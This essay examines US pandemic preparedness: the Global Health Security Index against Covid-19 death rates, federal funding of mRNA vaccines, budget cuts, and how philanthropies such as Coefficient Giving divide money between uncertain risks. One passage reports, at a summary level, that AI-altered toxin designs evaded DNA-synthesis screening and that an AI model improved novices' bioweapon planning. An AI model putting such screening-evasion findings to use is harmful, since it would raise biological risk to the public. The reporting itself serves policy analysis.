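In October 2019, shortly before Covid-19 appeared, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American nonprofit, published the Global Health Security Index with the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit. The index scored 195 countries from 0 to 100 on how well they could prevent, detect and respond to an outbreak. The United States came first with 83.5, and the average score was about 40.

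Sharfstein and Lurie write that the United States led five of the index's six categories. *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses* (Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues, 2020) lists scores that put the country first in four: prevention, early detection, the health system and compliance with international norms. It was second to Britain in rapid response and 19th in "risk environment", which covers conditions such as political stability and government effectiveness. President Trump cited the overall ranking at a press conference on February 26, 2020. Just over two years later, more than a million Americans had died of Covid-19.

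### Preparedness scores and death rates

Abbey and colleagues compared the index with early results in 36 members of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries. They ranked the countries on cases, deaths, tests and recoveries up to May 15, 2020. New Zealand came first, though it was 35th in the world on the index. The United States came 32nd and Britain 35th. But the data were poor. New Zealand's recovery rate was listed as 124 percent and Britain's as below 1 percent, and some countries counted tests while others counted people tested.

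*The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* also found a weak tendency for countries with higher scores to have more deaths per million by July 2020. The correlation was 0.31 for the index and 0.37 for a similar evaluation by the World Health Organization (WHO). The pattern later reversed in the larger European Union countries and Britain, where Goldschmidt's *The Global Health Security Index* (2022) found a correlation between scores and death rates of 0.52 early in the pandemic, none by the end of 2020, and −0.55 by July 2021. Perhaps the virus reached busy travel hubs first, before their governments could use much of what they had prepared.

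*The Global Health Security Index and Its Role in Shaping National COVID-19* (Prasiska, Osei and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 20 studies of the index, 12 of which looked at mortality. Of those 12, seven found more deaths in countries with higher scores, three found fewer and three found no relationship. These counts add up to 13 because one study, whose result reversed after 2021, is counted twice.

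Many of these comparisons had two serious flaws. Well-prepared countries tend to have older populations, and Covid-19 was far deadlier for old people. These countries also count their dead more completely. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues, 2024) estimated that official figures captured about 75 percent of Covid-19 deaths in high-income countries but only 9 percent in sub-Saharan Africa. A country with good records could therefore appear to have done worse than one that did not record most of its deaths.

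Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, tried to correct both problems for 183 countries. They used estimates of excess deaths, meaning deaths above the normal number, for 2020 and 2021. They then adjusted for age:

*mortality ratio = a country's excess deaths ÷ the deaths it would have had if people of each age had died of Covid-19 at the American rate*

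Higher scores were associated with slightly more deaths before the age adjustment (a correlation of 0.11) and with fewer deaths after it (−0.39). Once the researchers also adjusted for national income, each additional five points on the index was associated with a mortality ratio 0.21 lower. The world average ratio was 1.79.

This result depends heavily on which estimates of excess deaths are used. The researchers used estimates from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, which models deaths where records are missing. When they substituted estimates from WHO or The Economist, the benefit disappeared. Those estimates rely more on reported deaths and may miss more deaths in poor countries. But the institute's model fills gaps partly from other facts about each country, so it could create some of the relationship between preparedness and deaths. Some of the researchers worked for NTI,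 which helps run the index. The 2024 study also found a benefit before vaccines were widely available, but it used the same institute's estimates, so it is not independent confirmation.

Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022) used that institute's data in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* but reached a different conclusion. They covered 177 countries up to September 2021 and looked separately at infections per person and deaths per infection. After adjusting for factors that governments mostly cannot control, such as age, altitude and season, and for others such as income, they found that none of the 12 preparedness measures they tested had a meaningful relationship with either outcome. Preparedness may have reduced both outcomes slightly, which could noticeably lower total deaths without showing up in either one.

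Countries where people trusted the government and one another had fewer infections, as did countries with less corruption. If the relationship is causal, raising every country to at least Denmark's level of trust in government would have cut global infections by 13 percent, and doing the same for trust in other people would have cut them by 40 percent. Causation is far from certain, because Bollyky and colleagues tested each factor separately, and countries with little trust between people also tend to have more inequality and corruption. The background factors left about 61 percent of the variation in infections unexplained.

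The two research groups disagree less about parts of the index than about the whole. In the 2023 study by Ledesma and colleagues, the risk environment had the strongest relationship with deaths and was the only category still associated with fewer deaths under the WHO and Economist estimates. The table shows their income-adjusted results for some narrower measures. A range that includes zero is consistent with no effect.

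| Measure in the index | Change in mortality ratio for each 5 points | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Government effectiveness | −0.21 | −0.32 to −0.10 |
| Access to communications infrastructure | −0.17 | −0.30 to −0.04 |
| Investigation of individual cases | −0.09 | −0.17 to −0.01 |
| Epidemiology workforce | −0.07 | −0.15 to 0.01 |
| Medical countermeasures and deployment of staff | −0.02 | −0.09 to 0.04 |
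| Links between health and security agencies | −0.02 | −0.06 to 0.03 |

The last two measures are closest to what American biodefense programs bought, and they had almost no relationship with deaths. This doesn't prove countermeasures are useless, since few countries had any designed for a new coronavirus and most eventually bought vaccines from abroad.

A later study, *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026), avoids the problem of modeled deaths by using only the 59 countries with complete monthly death records. Across all 59, countries with higher scores on the index had fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. But most of the difference disappeared when the researchers compared advanced economies only with one another and emerging economies only with one another. The index may therefore have been measuring the general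 advantages of being a rich, well-run country. The sample is small and contains few poor countries, so a modest benefit from preparedness is still possible.

The United States did badly even after adjustment for age. Among 57 high-income countries in the 2023 study, it had the 41st-lowest mortality ratio. Its high score had measured what the country had, but the federal and state governments then used much of it poorly.

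### Where the vaccines came from

The vaccines were the clearest American success. By one estimate, Covid-19 vaccines prevented 1.1 million deaths in the United States and 20 million worldwide in their first year. About 92 percent of fully vaccinated Americans received an mRNA vaccine, which gives cells temporary instructions for making a harmless piece of the virus so that the immune system learns to recognize it.

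Lalani, Nagar and colleagues (2023), in *US public investment in development of mRNA covid-19 vaccines*, traced the federal money behind these vaccines. They identified 205 scientists responsible for the key inventions and read the summaries of their NIH grants to see which were directly relevant. They then added contracts from the Defense Department and from BARDA, the HHS office that pays for late-stage development. The amounts below are in millions of 2022 dollars.

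| Agency | Research and development, 1985–2019 | Research and development, January 2020–March 2022 | Vaccine purchases, January 2020–March 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BARDA | 148 | 1,825 | 21,842 |
| Defense Department | 72 | none found | 7,368 |
| NIH | 116 | 540 | none |
| *Total* | *337* | *2,366* | *29,210* |

The $337 million is a minimum. Lalani and colleagues found another 603 NIH grants, worth $5.9 billion, that were indirectly connected. They also did not count money from companies or from foreign governments such as Canada's, which paid for much of the early work on the fatty particles that carry mRNA into cells.

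Some of the most important discoveries had little to do with biodefense. Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman of the University of Pennsylvania worked out how to alter mRNA so that it didn't provoke a violent immune reaction. Another line of research began with a failed 1966 vaccine against respiratory syncytial virus, a common infection. In 2013 scientists identified the shape one of the virus's proteins takes before the virus enters a cell, and found that this shape made a better vaccine target. Barney Graham of NIH and his collaborators applied the idea to coronaviruses, and in early 2020 researchers needed only weeks to describe the new coronavirus's spike protein. Sharfstein and Lurie also credit research that followed the 2003 SARS outbreak, and say the search for better influenza vaccines sped up work on mRNA.

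Biodefense agencies paid for much of the next step, turning mRNA into a product. The Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, funded CureVac and Moderna. The first human trial of an mRNA vaccine, against rabies, began in 2013. In 2016 BARDA awarded Moderna $148 million for a vaccine against Zika, a mosquito-borne virus then spreading through the Americas. This was the largest single item before the pandemic. BARDA, the Defense Department and NIAID together supplied about 95 percent of the $337 million, although much of NIAID's work was ordinary research on infection.

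The government then used purchasing powers from the 2006 law that created BARDA. It paid for several vaccines at once and promised to buy doses before anyone knew whether they worked. Project BioShield had made a similar promise to VaxGen, but would pay only on delivery. For Covid-19 the government also shared the cost of development, and by March 2022 it had put $1.8 billion into Moderna's clinical trials. Taxpayers would have lost a great deal if the vaccines had failed, but waiting for proof would have delayed the vaccines while thousands of people died each day.

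The $31.9 billion total comes to roughly $30,000 for each American death prevented in the first year, a cost that few health programs in wealthy countries can match. That figure leaves out the cost of giving the shots, and other vaccines prevented a small share of those deaths. It also leaves out deaths prevented abroad or after the first year, although half of the two billion doses were for donation to other countries.

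### Tests, data, staff and supplies

The United States had scored 98.2 out of 100 for early detection, but the CDC failed to produce a working test quickly. Federal rules also slowed the use of other diagnostic equipment. In the first months, health departments did not have enough tests to tell where the virus was spreading.

Old laboratory computer systems delayed reports, and agencies could not reliably track what hospitals needed. This worsened shortages of supplies and medicines, and the masks used from the stockpile in 2009 had not been replaced. Federal agencies had faced similar problems during that year's influenza pandemic, when they had trouble getting data from health departments, providing enough tests and counting available hospital beds. But the 2009 strain was milder than officials had feared, and no major reform followed.

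Health departments also lacked staff. Tens of thousands of public health workers lost their jobs after the 2008 financial crisis, and more left in the years that followed, which made it hard to organize testing, contact tracing and vaccination. During the pandemic, health officials resigned after relentless attacks, and more than 20 state legislatures reduced health departments' emergency powers.

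Federal spending was more effective at developing products than at getting them to patients. Companies developed effective antibody treatments, but the government struggled to coordinate their use with hospitals and clinics. Researchers in other countries were quicker to complete trials showing which treatments worked. Millions of Americans refused the vaccine, often because they believed false claims about it. Bollyky and colleagues found that, among countries rich enough to obtain plenty of doses, those with more trust had higher vaccination rates.

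More money would probably have helped health departments hire staff and buy computer systems, provided they expected the funding to last. It might not have prevented the failure of CDC's test, since the agency already had laboratories and experts. A larger preparedness grant also could not have done much about the conflicting advice from governors, federal officials and the president.

### How far Covid-19 supports the critics

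Critics had warned for years that bioterrorism programs neglected ordinary public health, and the shortages of staff and usable data support that criticism. Cohen, Gould and Sidel went further in 2004 and called the programs a waste of public health resources, with no evidence of benefit. They wrote before BARDA existed, and it's now hard to say the same of biodefense as a whole, because agencies with a biodefense mission helped develop the Covid-19 vaccines and then bought them.

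That success doesn't justify everything else in the budget. The $337 million behind the vaccines, spent over 35 years, is less than HHS paid for its supply of the smallpox drug tecovirimat. It equals about half of one percent of the $60.7 billion in civilian biodefense spending that Sell and Watson counted for 2001 to 2011. The true share is higher, because the $337 million leaves out staff, laboratories and contracting experience that also helped. Still, the government could have bought much less anthrax vaccine without weakening its Covid-19 vaccine program.

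Klotz's criticism of the "one bug, one drug" strategy looks best in retrospect. Scientists could adapt an mRNA vaccine to a new virus by changing its instructions, while stockpiled anthrax vaccine was no use against Covid-19. The pandemic also gives some support to the 758 microbiologists who protested in 2005. They had argued for research on organisms chosen for their scientific value, and work on a common childhood virus proved useful in the pandemic. But most of them studied bacteria, and the vaccine's history doesn't show that their own grants would have been as productive.

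Covid-19 provides almost no evidence about the probability of a biological attack. If terrorists had released smallpox in 2020, the stockpiled smallpox vaccine would have looked like a wise purchase, even though officials in 2010 would have had the same information. A fair judgment of their spending has to rest on what they knew beforehand. By 2010 they had seen SARS and an influenza pandemic that exposed several weaknesses in the response. This was enough to justify spending more on data systems and health department staff, even for an official who took smallpox seriously.

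### Budgets since the emergency

Emergency money arrived in 2020, but much of it was temporary. Sharfstein and Lurie argue that health departments could not easily use such money for permanent staff or new computer systems. This problem can be hard to see in annual budget tables. The Congressional Research Service's *Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education* (2026), for instance, generally excludes emergency funds from its totals.

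Covid-19 exposed weak health departments, but the government did not restore their preparedness grants to the 2002 level. States and other jurisdictions received $654 million in fiscal year 2024, 30 percent less than in 2002 even before adjusting for inflation. *Biodefense Blind Spot* (Nabi 2026) gives a larger figure of $735 million for 2024, which may include money that CDC kept to run the program, and puts all pandemic preparedness spending that year at about $20 billion. By those figures, the grants were slightly under 4 percent of the total, although Nabi describes them as less than 3 percent. Most of the rest went to work such as vaccine development, clinical trials and disease surveillance.

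The House passed the health spending bill for fiscal year 2026 on January 22, 2026, nearly four months into the fiscal year, and it became law on February 3, according to the Institute for Health Policy and Leadership (2026). The law provided $116.8 billion for HHS and continued to fund BARDA, Project BioShield and the stockpile, as OncoDaily's *$48.7 Billion for Research, $116.8 Billion for HHS* reports. The health emergency agencies want $53.5 billion for fiscal years 2027 to 2029, or almost $18 billion a year, while flat funding would provide less than $7 billion. This gap is too wide to explain only by an agency's incentive to make its needs look large.

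HHS has also cut its support for mRNA vaccines, the technology behind its greatest success. In May 2025 it revoked a nearly $600 million contract with Moderna for a bird flu vaccine, according to The Cancer Letter's *HHS halts nearly $500M in mRNA-related vaccine contracts*. On August 5 it announced that it would end 22 more mRNA vaccine projects, worth nearly $500 million. Together, the Moderna contract and these projects were worth about three times what the government had directly invested in mRNA vaccines before the pandemic. HHS let a few nearly finished contracts continue and said the decision did not affect other uses of mRNA in the department.

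Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, said the data showed that mRNA vaccines "fail to protect effectively against upper respiratory infections like COVID and flu". He wanted to move their funding to vaccines that would keep working as viruses mutate, including ones made from whole viruses. Scientists told Science News, in *mRNA vaccines hold promise for many diseases*, that the government's claims about safety and effectiveness were wrong. A vaccine can be poor at preventing infection and still prevent most deaths, but Kennedy's statement did not distinguish between protection against infection and protection against death.

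A broad vaccine that already covered the next pandemic virus would be better than one scientists had to design after the virus appeared, but nobody can count on having a broad one in time. Manufacturers usually have to grow a virus before they can make a whole-virus vaccine, while mRNA developers can start from its genetic sequence. Giving up new mRNA projects therefore removes some protection against a virus that existing vaccines don't cover.

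### The argument that deliberate attack is now neglected

Nabi, a physician and senior fellow at the Aspen Institute, makes nearly the opposite complaint from the one critics made in 2005. He argues that planning for pandemics and biological weapons together made sense when both involved pathogens that had evolved in similar ways, but that someone using AI might design an agent to escape the tests, drugs and vaccines that governments have prepared for natural diseases.

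The 2022 National Biodefense Strategy covers natural, accidental and deliberate threats and involves 15 federal agencies. It aims to have tests for a particular pathogen within 30 days, repurposed treatments within 90 and vaccines within 100. Nabi says it doesn't discuss how to identify an attacker, which a natural outbreak never requires. CDC's genetic surveillance looks for variants of known pathogens in patient samples, and he thinks it would miss an artificial agent unlike anything in nature. He wants the government to also monitor orders for synthetic DNA and unusual purchases of laboratory equipment.

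His best evidence concerns companies that make DNA to order, many of which use software to check whether a customer has requested something dangerous. In October 2025, researchers from Microsoft reported using AI to produce 76,000 altered designs for 72 harmful proteins, including ricin and botulinum toxin. For some proteins, existing software missed every altered version. Updated software caught 97 percent of the designs, but the researchers warned that later AI tools might create proteins with no recognizable similarity to known ones.

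This is a real weakness, but it is limited evidence about engineered pandemics because toxins do not spread from person to person. Nabi also cites tests in which novices planned biological weapons production significantly better with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 than with Google searches. Some of his details are unreliable. For example, he cites a December 2024 study of OpenAI's o3 but dates the model's release to April 2025. He acknowledges that the National Academies concluded in March 2025 that AI could not yet design a working pandemic pathogen from scratch. AI has advanced so much since then that this conclusion is no longer very reassuring.

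His claim that pandemic spending crowds out protection against attack has less support. Up to 2021, HHS still spent most of its money for stockpile products on anthrax and smallpox, two classic weapons threats. If deliberate attack is now neglected, the gap is in protecting against new agents and in preventing attacks. Rapid vaccine development would help against many engineered viruses too, because scientists can design a vaccine for a virus they have never seen. The cancellation of mRNA projects therefore reduces protection against both natural and engineered outbreaks.

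The prevention work Nabi wants would also be cheap by biodefense standards. He endorses a proposal to give the National Institute of Standards and Technology at least $8 million to $10 million a year for AI safety work, including that of its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates advanced models. Ten million dollars is 0.05 percent of the $20 billion he counts for pandemic preparedness, so the government could fund the work without cutting pandemic programs. Yet the administration had proposed a 35 percent cut to the center for fiscal year 2026.

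Closing the gap in DNA screening would take legal authority as well as money. Under the rules Nabi describes, researchers with federal grants must use companies that screen their orders, but commercial customers can buy elsewhere. He proposes a federal screening system that companies would have strong incentives to join, and wants DHS's office for countering weapons of mass destruction to enforce mandatory screening. DHS has closed that office, so another agency would need the authority and the staff.

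## How philanthropists choose between long shots and steady gains

Congress and federal agencies divided the biodefense budget, but private donors make many of the funding decisions in AI safety. They don't have to persuade voters, so they can pay for work that will probably fail. Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, has explained its choices in unusual detail. It funds AI safety, biosecurity, global health and farm animal welfare, mostly with money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has given away $7 billion so far, according to *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026).

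### Hits-based giving

Hits-based giving means accepting that most grants will fail in the hope that a few succeed enormously. Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving* compares two grants of $1 million. One would certainly prevent 500 premature deaths, and the other has a 10 percent chance of preventing 5,000 and a 90 percent chance of achieving nothing. Both prevent 500 deaths on average, so Coefficient Giving considers them equally promising. The long shot would be the better grant at an 11 percent chance of success and the worse one at 9 percent.

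In 2016 Open Philanthropy said it was open to funding work that was more than 90 percent likely to fail. It argued that donors can wait decades for results and back ideas that would be hard to justify to the public. Ideas with strong evidence and wide appeal have probably found money already. It also cited past successes, including the Rockefeller Foundation's funding of crop research that helped start the Green Revolution and Katharine McCormick's funding of research that led to the birth control pill.

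These examples show that an unlikely project can succeed enormously, but they don't show how often that happens, because few people write histories of the gambles that failed. A forum post called *How many hits does hits-based giving get?* offered $1,500 to anyone who would study the question. It described Open Philanthropy's approach as one in which 90 percent of grants have no impact. That overstates the policy, which was to accept such odds when the possible benefit was large enough. Coefficient Giving now expects many of its grants to perform about as well as predicted.

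Its record includes both outcomes. In 2019 it gave $250,000 to a student side project that became MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers that now takes around 100 people at a time. After Covid-19 it paid for advocacy for pandemic preparedness, but most of the proposed government funding never came. The advocacy may still have been a good bet. For example, a $10 million campaign with a 5 percent chance of adding $1 billion to preparedness budgets would add $50 million on average.

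### The minimum return on a health grant

To compare health and economic grants, Coefficient Giving measures benefits in a common unit, the value of giving $1 to someone who earns $50,000 a year. It assumes a dollar is worth 100 times as much to someone who earns $500 a year, and it values a year of healthy life at 100,000 units. A grant that saves a healthy year for every $50 therefore produces 2,000 units per dollar, or "2,000x".

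Coefficient Giving's *Cost-Effectiveness* applies this to a cheap scanner that detects lead in paint. For the scanner to help, it has to pass official tests, regulators have to use it, and they then have to get lead out of the paint market. Multiplying the estimated chances of these steps by the benefit gives about 23,000 healthy years for $350,000, a return of roughly 6,500x. A long shot can qualify in the same way, because a 10 percent chance of a 30,000x return counts as much as a near-certain 3,000x return.

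Coefficient Giving usually rejects health grants whose expected return is below a minimum, which it calls its bar. In December 2025 it lowered the bar from about 2,100x to 2,000x. In July 2026 it halved the bar to 1,000x, which means paying up to $100 for a year of healthy life. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) attributes the change mainly to the prospect of much more money from its own main funder and from other donors. A funder with more money can pay for less effective options after funding its best ones, so its last dollar does less good.

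The increase went to programs recommended by GiveWell, a charity evaluator that specializes in well-tested global health work. GiveWell had lowered its own minimum for grants from 8 to 6 times the value of cash transfers to poor households, while Coefficient Giving's new minimum was equivalent to only about 4.5 on that scale. GiveWell's next grant therefore looked better than Coefficient Giving's next health grant, and moving money to GiveWell would do more good until the two were equally effective.

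The bar covers only global health and wellbeing, so Coefficient Giving doesn't use it to compare AI safety grants with bed nets.

### Why a donor spreads money

Investors also divide money among uncertain options, but for a different reason. In economist Harry Markowitz's 1952 theory, an investor wants a high expected return and a low variance, meaning returns that don't swing widely. If two stocks have the same expected return and variance and move independently, putting half the money in each keeps the expected return the same and halves the variance.

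A donor who cares only about how much good their grants do on average gains nothing from lower variance. Ten independent grants that each have a 10 percent chance of preventing 5,000 deaths would together prevent 5,000 on average. So would a single grant ten times as large with a 10 percent chance of preventing 50,000. The ten grants have a 65 percent chance of at least one success, compared with 10 percent for the single grant, but this donor would be indifferent between the two options.

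Such a donor spreads money mainly because returns diminish. *Statistical foundations for worldview diversification* illustrates this with a model that omits diminishing returns. In that model, every extra dollar does as much good as the first, so the donor should give everything to whichever cause looks best on average, however uncertain the comparison.

In *Worldview Diversification* (2016), Karnofsky guessed that in fields such as AI risk, ten times the money might accomplish only twice as much. He imagined ten causes, one of them five times as good as each of the others. Suppose a tenth of the budget achieves 1 unit of good in an ordinary cause and 5 in the best one. Spreading the budget evenly then achieves 14 units, while putting it all into the best cause only doubles that cause's 5 units to 10. By the same arithmetic, concentrating the money beats an even split once the best cause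 is more than nine times as good as the others.

Some causes differ by far more than that. Karnofsky estimated that campaigns for better treatment of hens did about 10,000 times as much good per dollar as the best global health charity if a year of a chicken's life mattered as much as a year of a human's. If chickens didn't matter at all, the campaigns did no good. Diminishing returns can't settle a choice like this, so Karnofsky proposed *worldview diversification*, which means dividing a budget among several sets of moral and factual assumptions instead of giving it all to the one that scores best.

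Averaging across moral views fails partly because the answer can depend on the unit, as Open Philanthropy explained in 2018. Suppose a donor thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a chicken matters 1 percent as much as a human and a 50 percent chance that it doesn't matter at all. Measured in human lives, a chicken is worth 0.5 percent of a human on average, and the hen campaigns win easily. But if the donor keeps the same beliefs and measures in chicken lives, a human is worth either 100 chickens or an astronomical number, so the average is astronomical and the health charity wins.

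Open Philanthropy planned to divide its money into separate funds, each with its own standards. It expected to put at least half into work on the long-term future, including preventing global catastrophes, and about 10 percent into "straightforward charity" such as GiveWell's recommendations. Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* now lists four worldviews, based on global health, catastrophic risk, scientific progress and animals. Coefficient Giving accepts that dividing money this way will not maximize good by any single standard.

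Sempere (2023) objects in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* that if the funds negotiate, the values they settle on will depend on who bargains best. He suspects that donors would do better to decide how much they value each kind of outcome and then maximize the total value. This is good advice for much of AI safety. Fraud and loss of control would harm many of the same people, so a donor who counts only people alive today can compare them on one scale. The comparison is harder for a donor who also counts future generations, because people disagree about how much weight those generations deserve.

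### Dividing $300 million between two threats

Diminishing returns can be turned into a rule for dividing a budget. Suppose a threat causes an expected loss of *R* a year if nobody works on it, and spending *x* leaves

*R · exp(−k·x)*

The number *k* measures how quickly money reduces the loss. If *k* is 0.01 per million dollars, the first $1 million removes about 1 percent of the loss, and each $69 million halves the remaining loss.

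The next $1 million spent on threat *i* prevents approximately

*k · R_i · exp(−k·x_i)*

where *x_i* is the amount already spent on it. If this figure is higher for one threat than for another, moving money to the first prevents more harm. The best division therefore makes the figure equal for every threat that receives money. A threat gets nothing if even its first dollar would do less than the last dollar spent elsewhere.

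A funder with $300 million a year might face two threats, both with *k* at 0.01. A frequent failure costs $1 billion a year. A catastrophe has a 0.5 percent chance of happening each year and would cost $1 trillion, so its expected loss is $5 billion a year. The first dollar spent on the catastrophe prevents $50 of expected loss, compared with $10 for the frequent failure. All the money should go to the catastrophe until its next dollar prevents only $10, which happens at about $161 million. The two should share the remaining $139 million equally, so the catastrophe gets about $230 million in total and the frequent failure about $70 million.

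The same answer comes from setting the two expressions equal and taking logarithms:

*x₁ − x₂ = ln(R₁ ÷ R₂) ÷ k = ln(5) ÷ 0.01 ≈ 161*

The table shows what other divisions would cost, in millions of dollars.

| Catastrophe | Frequent failure | Expected yearly loss remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 1,249 |
| 250 | 50 | 1,017 |
| 230 | 70 | 998 |
| 150 | 150 | 1,339 |
| 0 | 300 | 5,050 |

Dividing the money in proportion to expected loss, 250 to 50, is almost as good as the best division here, but this is partly luck. With a budget of $100 million, it would be best to spend everything on the catastrophe, while a proportional split would still give the frequent failure a sixth of the money.

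The result also depends on numbers that nobody can measure well. The next table shows how the best division of the $300 million shifts when one assumption changes at a time.

| Assumption | Catastrophe | Frequent failure |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 230 | 70 |
| Yearly probability of 0.05% | 115 | 185 |
| Yearly probability of 5% | 300 | 0 |
| *k* for the catastrophe ten times lower | 210 | 90 |
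| *k* for the catastrophe 100 times lower | under 1 | over 299 |

Two people who disagree only about whether the probability of the catastrophe is 0.05 percent or 5 percent should therefore recommend very different budgets. Disagreement about how effective the work is can matter just as much. Reducing effectiveness (*k*) tenfold has little effect on the budget because, in this model, less effective work also runs out of good opportunities more slowly. Reducing it a hundredfold removes almost all the funding for work on the catastrophe.

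The exponential curve is a guess. In an older technical post, Open Philanthropy modeled GiveWell's opportunities with a flatter curve, on which doubling the funding reduces the value of the next dollar by 23 percent. It expected returns to research and advocacy to be closer to logarithmic, where doubling the funding halves that value. On the exponential curve, raising funding from $70 million to $140 million also halves it, but raising funding from $230 million to $460 million cuts it by 90 percent. That drop is probably too steep for a field that can keep training people and opening new lines of research.

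Returns may also rise at first. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger writes that many of its best grants became possible only after its staff recruited a founder or helped create an organization. Nobody could have ranked those grants beforehand, because there was nothing to fund yet. Money may not be the main constraint either. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) identifies staff time as the main limit on that work. The formula also assumes that each dollar helps with only one threat, which isn't true of all-hazards work.

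### Counting everyone else's money first

In the formula, *x* is total spending on a threat from all sources. A small funder who ignores other people's spending can reach the opposite of the right answer.

Suppose a foundation has $10 million for the two threats above. If it were the only funder, it should spend everything on the catastrophe. But if others already spend $250 million on the catastrophe and $20 million on the frequent failure, another dollar prevents about $4 of expected loss from the catastrophe and $8 from the frequent failure, so all $10 million should go to the frequent failure. The foundation's job is to move total spending closer to the ideal 230-to-70 split, and dividing its own money in that ratio would send most of it to the wrong threat.

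This is also why advice for large donors doesn't suit small ones. Karnofsky thought worldview diversification made sense for large funders but not for someone giving $100 or even $100,000 a year. A gift that size barely changes the value of the next dollar in any field, so the donor can give it all to the best option.

Other funders' plans are hard to predict, however. GiveWell's median forecast for 2024 was $421 million from donors other than Open Philanthropy, but it raised $307 million. Donors also react to one another. After the $1 billion commitment in July 2026, one commenter on the forum post *$1 billion grant to GiveWell* suggested that GiveWell's other donors could now give elsewhere, since the grant covered most or all of its expected grantmaking for the year. Another replied that GiveWell could make more grants if it received more money. Coefficient Giving thought it would be rational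 for some money to move elsewhere, but that donors could easily move too much. If every smaller donor assumes that a large one has covered a field, the field may get less money than any of them intended.

In *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026), Coefficient Giving says it is spending more now partly because it expects other donors to spend more later, when the best opportunities will be harder to find. It acknowledges that much of that future money depends on volatile assets and may never arrive.

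### When enormous stakes take the whole budget

In the two-threat example, both threats receive money only because the catastrophe is fairly small. With the same budget and the same *k*, the catastrophe receives the whole budget once its expected loss is about 20 times that of the frequent failure. At a yearly probability of 0.5 percent, that means a catastrophe costing just over $4 trillion. Human extinction would be far worse, and anyone who counts future generations will put the loss higher still.

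The problem gets worse as the stakes grow, because a large enough loss can make up for any low probability. Philosophers illustrate this with "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger asks for your wallet and promises an enormous benefit in return. You don't believe him, but he can keep raising his offer until the expected value of handing over the wallet exceeds that of keeping it. Charities could win grants the same way, by describing ever larger disasters that nobody can rule out.

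One answer is that the larger a promise is, the less likely we should think it is to be kept. A stranger who offers a trillion dollars is less believable than one who offers twenty. If his credibility falls faster than his promise rises, he gains nothing by promising more. This reasoning protects a donor from invented threats, but it doesn't show that every large threat is improbable.

The objection is also weaker against AI safety than people sometimes assume. Berger told Smith that his organization took up AI about ten years ago as "a low probability, but a really big outcome". A low probability need not be tiny. A 0.5 percent yearly chance adds up to 22 percent over 50 years, well within the range that governments plan for. But a donor should also ask how likely a grant is to change the outcome. In the example, the first $1 million lowers the chance of catastrophe that year by 1 in 20,000.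 That may be worth the money, but nobody could confirm such a small change by watching what happens.

Karnofsky knew of people who thought the long-term future should come first even if the arguments for it were more than 99 percent likely to be mistaken. He rejected this view because he was also unsure about expected value as a method. Dividing the money into separate funds reflects that doubt, because no fund can lose money to another, however high the claimed stakes. The size of each fund is still a matter of judgment, and someone fully convinced by the argument about the long-term future would consider the money in the other funds largely wasted.

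### Why the best estimate is probably too high

A funder that picks the highest-rated of many uncertain grants will tend to pick one it has overestimated. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that this happens even if the estimates are unbiased. They imagined three options that are all worth zero. An analyst's estimate of each is right on average but typically off by about one unit. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the chosen option is worth, on average, 0.85 less than its estimate.

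The optimizer's curse is weaker when one option really is better than the others. When the true values are one unit apart, the analyst picks the best option 73 percent of the time and is disappointed by 0.54 on average. The original paper gave 0.22 because of a programming error, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected.

The highest of several estimates tends to be an overestimate, and this is a bigger problem for long shots than for steady programs because their estimates are less precise. Suppose a well-tested program prevents 10 deaths per $100,000, and ten speculative projects would each prevent 5 for the same money, but the estimates for those projects are typically off by 5. The highest of the ten estimates will average almost 13 and will exceed 10 about 82 percent of the time. A funder who takes the estimates at face value will therefore usually choose a project that does half as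 much good as the tested program.

Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2026* (2025) offers some evidence of this. It describes an exercise in which Coefficient Giving and GiveWell assessed samples of each other's grants. They nearly agreed about GiveWell's grants, with Coefficient Giving's estimates 1.11 times as high. For Coefficient Giving's own grants, which include more research and policy work, its estimates were roughly three times GiveWell's, up from 1.27 times in 2022. Different researchers looked at different grants each time, and GiveWell may be too skeptical of long shots. But Coefficient Giving gave the two sets of researchers equal weight and made a larger allowance for the difference. It also suspects that its models are more often optimistic than pessimistic.

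### Pulling weak estimates back toward the average

The usual remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, which is what one would have believed about such a project before seeing the estimate. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, notes that Smith and Winkler used a version called hierarchical Bayesian analysis. It uses the whole group of options to work out how far to pull each estimate back toward the average. If both the prior and the errors follow a bell curve, the adjusted value is

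*prior average + (estimate − prior average) × prior variance ÷ (prior variance + error variance)*

A precise estimate hardly moves, while a very rough one moves most of the way back to the prior average.

Karnofsky's *Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally (Even When They're Unbiased)* applies this reasoning to a donor whose prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the donor hears a claim of size *X* with a standard error of *X*, the adjusted value is *X* ÷ (*X*² + 1). A claim of 10 shrinks to about 0.1 and a claim of 1,000 to about 0.001, so the mugger's offer becomes less attractive as he promises more.

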